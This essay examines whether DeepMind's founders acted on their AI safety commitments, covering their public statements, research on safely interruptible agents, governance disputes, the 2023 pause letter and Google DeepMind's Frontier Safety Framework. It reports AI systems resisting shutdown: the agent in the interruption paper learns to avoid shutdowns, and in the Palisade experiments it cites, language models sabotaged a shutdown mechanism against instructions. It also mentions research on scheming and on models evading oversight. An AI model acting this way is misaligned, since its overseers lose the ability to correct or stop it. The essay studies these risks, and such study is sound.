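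A signatory could call existential risk a distraction without contradicting the letter, which never mentions it. That view also fits the near-term half of the priorities document, which covers jobs, law and the ethics of systems already in use. Suleyman complained that hype about an existential threat was overshadowing AI's potential to help with food insecurity, global warming and inequality. Business Insider reported that he also spent several minutes on slides about impending natural disasters.

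Suleyman's next remark is harder to reconcile with the document's long-term half. He described AI as a tool "that we control and that we direct, whose capabilities we limit", and compared it to washing machines and tractors. Russell and his co-authors had warned that, unlike a washing machine, a more capable machine might have reason to stop people switching it off. If Suleyman meant the comparison to cover human-level AI, he was assuming that researchers would solve a problem they had barely begun to study. He may have been thinking only of the systems DeepMind had then, for which the comparison is reasonable.

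Suleyman kept to the same priorities in his essay *In 2018, AI will gain a moral compass*. He predicted that the ethics, safety and social impact of AI would become one of the most pressing areas of inquiry, and gave inequality, injustice and bias as examples.

### The extinction statement of 2023

All three founders signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It lists Hassabis as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Legg as its chief AGI scientist and Suleyman as chief executive of another company, Inflection AI. Few people who thought the risk negligible would sign such a statement, so these signatures are much better evidence of worry than those of 2015.

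Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that he had "thought long and hard" about signing and would have liked an extra sentence on the benefits of AI. He signed because he thought that people with standing in the field should challenge the claim that AI carries no risk. He said the risk of catastrophe was "nonzero", but that nobody knew how large it was or when a catastrophe might happen. So he was endorsing the belief that AI could be catastrophic without saying that the danger was near.

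Hassabis was also answering LeCun by name. He said LeCun had argued that there is a safe way to build AI and that people will therefore build it that way. Hassabis agreed that a safe way probably exists, but said nobody yet knew what it was. He also asked what would stop half the world from building AI the wrong way even if LeCun found the safe one. He thought that when someone claimed there was nothing to discuss, people could reply by pointing to the scientists who had signed the statement.

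Hassabis therefore had a public purpose in signing, but he also privately believed there was a risk. He told Mallaby he suspected it was "significant", though he thought things would go well if researchers had time to do the work properly.

In May 2023, Suleyman signed a statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. Less than four months later, he called "the existential-risk stuff" a "completely bonkers distraction" and said there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss, including privacy, bias and facial recognition (Confino, 2023, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*). He could have held this view when he signed the 2015 letter without contradicting himself, but it is much harder to reconcile with his signature in May 2023.

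He may have thought the danger real but manageable. In the same interview he said he wanted limits on recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, and suggested that it might need a licence, as handling anthrax does. He was also confident that governments could regulate AI. Elsewhere he has objected to talk of superintelligence on the grounds that people in policy circles found it completely speculative and decided that the subject was not for them. Someone who took the risk seriously could make the same objection, because it concerns how to persuade people.

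### Where the founders stood in 2026

By 2026 Hassabis no longer thought human-level AI was decades away. At Davos on 20 January he stood by his estimate of a 50 per cent chance that AI would match all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). The end of the decade would be about 15 years after he called human-level AI "many decades away". He expected slower progress in the natural sciences than in programming, because scientists often have to test a prediction by experiment, and he thought AI still could not come up with good questions or theories of its own.

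Hassabis considered the technical problems of safety solvable, given enough time and cooperation, and warned that a fragmented race would make them more dangerous. An audience member suggested that the absence of visible alien civilisations was the best argument for expecting AI to destroy us. Hassabis replied that if AI had destroyed those civilisations, we should still see the AI's own structures spreading across the galaxy. This answers the argument but does not show that AI is safe, and Hassabis did not claim that it did.

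In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published on 18 June, Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for "smart regulation". On 14 October he warned that recent hacking by AI agents was only the beginning and that serious disruption could follow without better security (*Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning*, The News International, 2026). By then he held all the beliefs that people had read into his signature in 2015, including that the danger was near.

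The positions of the other two in 2026 are less clear. Legg's signature in 2023 fits everything he had said since 2011, and nothing suggests that he has become less worried. Some of Suleyman's remarks in 2023 suggest a belief in long-term risk and others suggest doubt, and they are too old to show what he thought in 2026.

### Long-standing concern or a managed image

The evidence that DeepMind's concern was long-standing is good for Legg and fairly good for Hassabis. Hassabis first met Legg at a lecture on AI safety, and he recalled warning Musk about AI in 2012. Tallinn said his safety concerns had resonated with the team. But the stories about Hassabis became public mostly through later recollections by people who had reason to remember him as far-sighted. Legg's interview is stronger evidence because he gave it before the sale to Google and before the press took much interest in AI risk.

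Others can reply that the founders disagreed with one another, or said whatever suited the company. Suleyman told an audience that existential risk was a distraction and presented this as "our perspective", although Legg had called AI his number one risk for the century. Neither view appeared in the founders' joint essay. DeepMind belonged to Google by then, and newspapers were using pictures of killer robots to illustrate stories about its work, so it had a commercial reason to sound both responsible and reassuring.

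There is better evidence that DeepMind's founders disagreed about long-term risk than that they were managing the company's image. Legg and Suleyman differed in emphasis for years, and Suleyman still called existential risk a distraction after he had left DeepMind and no longer had its image to protect. Hassabis's statements are harder to interpret. He could sincerely have believed in 2012 that AI might destroy humanity and in 2015 that this was many decades off. But telling the press that there was nothing to worry about for "many, many decades" was also convenient for a company trying to build human-level AI as fast as it could.

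## Whether action followed the signatures

DeepMind's actions after January 2015 are better evidence of commitment than its founders' statements, provided those actions required some sacrifice. Safety research takes money for salaries and computing time, accepting outside oversight means giving up control, and holding back a product or a training run can let competitors get ahead. But even actions like these may not have resulted from the letter, since the founders had talked about safety for years before signing it and might have done the same things without it.

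### Research on interrupting machines

Laurent Orseau, one of the DeepMind researchers who signed the letter, worked with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, on a version of the shutdown problem from the priorities document. Both had been in San Juan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced their result on 1 June 2016 in *New paper* (2016). They presented it at a conference in New York later that month, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (2016).

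*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, begins with a robot in a warehouse. It earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching a box from outside, which matters more to its owner. But half the time it rains, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the walk outside, fetching a box earns 0.5 points on average. The robot learns to avoid shutdowns by staying indoors, purely because they reduce its score, although its owner's priorities have not changed.

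Under their definition, a learning agent is safely interruptible if its own choices come closer and closer to the ones that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent learns neither to dodge interruptions nor to provoke them. To achieve this, Orseau and Armstrong had the button override the agent's behaviour directly, instead of treating the interruption as one more event in the world. Once someone presses the button, the chance that the agent takes a given action is

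θ × (its chance under the override) + (1 − θ) × (its chance under the agent's own policy)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the override might be to stop moving or to step back from a cliff. θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1 during training, so early on the agent sometimes ignores the button. Otherwise, an agent that people always stopped at the same point would never learn what lies beyond it.

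Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. The standard methods Q-learning and Sarsa keep a score for every action in every situation and update it after each step. Q-learning combines the latest reward with the score of the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the score of the action the agent takes next, even if the override forced it. Sarsa's scores therefore fall wherever interruptions are common and reduce the agent's reward.

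The proof uses a small example in which a reward loses half its value with each step of delay. An agent can stay where it is and receive 0.9 at every step, for a total of 1.8 (0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on). It can also take a route that gives 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but on which an operator may force it into an action that gives no reward. If the operator does so at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75. Q-learning still values the route at 2 and continues to prefer it, while Sarsa uses the lower value and ends up staying where nobody can interrupt it.

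A small change fixes Sarsa by making it update its scores with an action its own policy would have picked instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker guarantee for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They offered this result as a counter-example to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown.

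The guarantees cover only behaviour after unlimited learning, and the results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can always recover from a mistake. They also assume that the designers have chosen the right reward, the problem the priorities document called validity. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether their approach would extend to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers now use descendants of those methods to train language models.

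Some of those models do interfere with shutdown. *williamkiely's shortform*, on LessWrong, cites 2025 experiments in which Palisade Research gave thirteen language models a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. In more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task. Some did so up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction to leave it alone. The 2016 proofs do not cover this case, but it is close to the one that worried Russell and his co-authors.

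Orseau and Armstrong's work came after the letter, but the letter probably did not cause it. Armstrong was a co-author of *Corrigibility*, and he had presented an early attempt at the interruption problem at the same workshop in January 2015. Orseau had co-written a paper in 2011, before he joined DeepMind, on how a learning agent might undermine its own reward. They thank people at the Oxford institute, MIRI and DeepMind in their acknowledgements, but not the Future of Life Institute. The San Juan meeting may still have helped, since it was small and both men spent a weekend there.

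### DeepMind's safety team

The meeting has a firmer connection with the people DeepMind hired. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár were two of the seven local organisers in San Juan, and both later joined DeepMind to work on safety. Krakovna says in the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna* that organising the institute's events let her meet AI researchers and pushed her doctoral work towards machine learning. But she was already concerned about AI safety before these events. She traces that concern to the "rationality community", a loose network that grew up partly around Yudkowsky's writings, and says it led her to help found the institute.

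Victoria Krakovna now works on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team, according to her profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Her past research topics include side effects and the incentives that might lead an AI system to seek power. More recently she has studied whether models scheme, that is, covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. One of her tools is the honeypot, a test that gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave.

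The interruption research is weak evidence of commitment, because any company that sells robots would want a working off switch. Research on scheming is somewhat better evidence, because its use in a product is less obvious. Still, a safety team costs little by Google's standards, and hiring one doesn't change who decides what to build.

### The ethics board and the founding of OpenAI

Google promised to create an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, a year before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted the promise. Suleyman pushed harder for the board than DeepMind's other founders did. Google never published the members' names, so outsiders could not judge how independent they were or whether they ever changed a decision.

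In 2015 DeepMind tried to act on the promise by arranging a secret oversight meeting of philosophers and technologists at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in Hawthorne, California. According to passages from Mallaby's biography that williamkiely quotes, Hassabis let Musk convene the meeting partly to secure the cooperation of potential rivals. He hoped that a single cooperative project would build human-level AI, because without competitors it could take the time to be careful.

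It failed at both. Musk listened to presentations by the three founders, then joined Sam Altman in founding OpenAI, which they announced in December 2015 as a non-profit alternative to Google and DeepMind. Reid Hoffman, another guest, was among its first backers. According to Mallaby, Hassabis was angry that people he had invited in good faith had used what they heard to set up a competitor. Musk was distrustful too, because he feared that a single large corporation would control AI. williamkiely writes that Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, also told Musk that Hassabis could not be trusted with human-level AI.

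People still argue about how much the Puerto Rico conference contributed to OpenAI's creation. One commenter on williamkiely's posts called it "well understood" that the conference and Bostrom's book led directly to OpenAI. At first williamkiely disagreed, but he later accepted that the AI safety community had been a major influence, partly because Tegmark had welcomed OpenAI's creation in *Life 3.0*. He still thought a rival to DeepMind would probably have appeared anyway, because a market with such high stakes attracts competitors.

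Musk's fear of AI and his rivalry with Hassabis both began before San Juan, which counts against a strong version of the claim. The meeting may have introduced him to useful people, such as Ilya Sutskever, whose biography is in the San Juan booklet and who left Google to co-found OpenAI. But the gathering at SpaceX was closer in time to OpenAI's founding and dealt with DeepMind's own plans, so it is the more likely trigger.

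### The failed negotiation with Google

DeepMind's leaders later negotiated with Google for independent control over their technology. Hassabis told Mallaby that they wanted to secure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning through a structure that would work even if neither side trusted the other. These talks are the strongest evidence that the founders were willing to risk their relationship with the company that paid for their computers in order to get oversight. They are weaker evidence that the founders wanted outsiders to oversee DeepMind itself, because independence from Google would also have given them more power.

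Google did not grant them the control they wanted, and Hassabis came to think the whole approach had been a mistake. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he told Mallaby. He thought a board would probably do the wrong thing "when it came to the crunch", and that anyone who wrote a safety charter years in advance would draw its lines in the wrong places. Demanding safeguards against Google had also implied that Google was untrustworthy, which made trust harder to build. He decided to work more closely with the company instead, so that he would take part in the discussion when a safety question came up. He described this as growing up, from "idealist to realist".

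He has a point about charters, since nobody in 2015 could have written good rules for the chatbots of 2023. But having a say in the company's decisions protects the public only if the person has enough influence to win an argument with Google and uses it well, and people outside the company can't see whether either is true. An outside board might fail in a crisis, but so might an executive whose career depends on the company, and the board at least has less to gain from continuing the work.

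TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* recounts that when Hassabis joined Google, he obtained a pledge that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. Ten years later the pledge was gone, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. Hassabis could cite this as proof that written promises do not last, but critics would also expect this outcome from a promise that no outsider could enforce.

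Outsiders have also complained about smaller matters. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, described a dispute over a late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lawmakers could accuse the company of breaking its word, but that gave them much less influence than the power to delay the release would have.

### The 2023 pause letter

In a new open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for much more than research. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key players. If they could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, backed regulation but did not commit to a pause, according to Fortune (2023).

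Hassabis refused to sign, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Mallaby that a pause by the signatories alone would be useless, because the whole world would have to stop, including China, and he asked who would monitor it. He also thought a long pause could make things worse. If chips and data centres kept improving for ten years while AI research stood still, a programmer in a garage would have the power of today's data centres when the moratorium ended. He called the present race "insane" but said it had only a few leaders, who all knew one another.

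The first objection is fair, though the letter did call for the pause to include every key player and for governments to step in if necessary. The second applies much more to a ten-year moratorium than to the six-month one the institute proposed. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years but by only about 19 per cent in six months. Safety researchers would also have had those six months to catch up.

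Hassabis's refusal to sign does not show that he was unconcerned about the risk. Yudkowsky also refused, because he considered a six-month pause far too weak. Hassabis's arguments may be sound, but they also suited his company, since stopping would have been especially damaging to Google that spring. ChatGPT had made OpenAI the public leader in AI, and about five months after its release Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime".

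Krakovna did sign. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a copy of the list on a careers blog, lists her eighteenth, as a DeepMind research scientist, eight places below Tallinn. The organisers admitted in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people had maliciously added false names before publication, but said that those at the top of the list were genuine. She also sits on the institute's board, so her signature is no surprise. It committed only her, and she had no power to stop a training run.

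### Restraint on paper

Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI laboratories in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The combined company has since written rules for when it would hold a model back. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions of these rules, the first from 17 May 2024 and the latest from 17 April 2026.

The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Some concern people using a model to make biological weapons, mount cyberattacks or manipulate others on a large scale. Another covers a model that could, at about the same cost, fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, which would be the first step of an intelligence explosion. A lower level applies once a model understands its situation and can evade basic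 oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control".

The company now has a procedure for these questions, which were research questions in 2015. It tests models for signs that they are nearing a critical level. If a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case before releasing it externally. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Staff must also write one before high-risk internal uses of models that can speed up AI research.

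The safeguard rules have large gaps. The requirement to show that deployment safeguards work does not apply to further development, so training can continue if the company considers the model secure enough against theft. The company may also consider rivals' models. If another public model with weaker safeguards can already give attackers the same help, releasing Google's adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

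It is also unclear who would say no, because the governance section is a single paragraph that names no person or committee. If a model poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with, the company only "aims" to tell the relevant government authorities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the update an improvement overall but called the governance section "thin" and found that the company still relied on its own judgement with little external accountability.

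The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2015 letter, now also grades Google DeepMind. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave the company a C overall. The score of 2.01, where 4.0 is an A, put it third of nine companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. It got a C− for governance and accountability and a D for existential safety, where no company scored above a D+. The seven outside experts who set the grades credited the company's research record but found no explicit strategy for keeping control of much more capable systems.

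The reviewers thought Google DeepMind had gone backwards on restraint. One judged that it had effectively voided the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its framework. The Future of Life Institute advised it to reverse this, and said it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The reviewers also saw a gap between Hassabis's public statements and Google's political behavior, and described the company as "largely uncooperative on policy".

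The institute is not neutral, since it had campaigned for a pause and one of its board members works at Google DeepMind. Stuart Russell, who helped draft the 2015 priorities document, was on the panel. But the complaint about governance is easy to check against the company's own text, which supports it. The verdict on existential safety depends more on judgement, and the panel was nearly as critical of Google DeepMind's closest competitors.

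Hassabis has meanwhile become more open to slowing down. The Future of Life Institute noted that he had said he would support a pause, but that such offers from the leading companies depended on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, and that none had offered to pause first. In July 2026, after the index's cut-off for evidence, he went further. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reported that he wanted the United States to set up a standards body and companies to give it new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. Such a body would provide some of the outside scrutiny that Google DeepMind lacks. It would also bind Google's competitors, so supporting it puts the company at much less of a disadvantage than pausing alone would.
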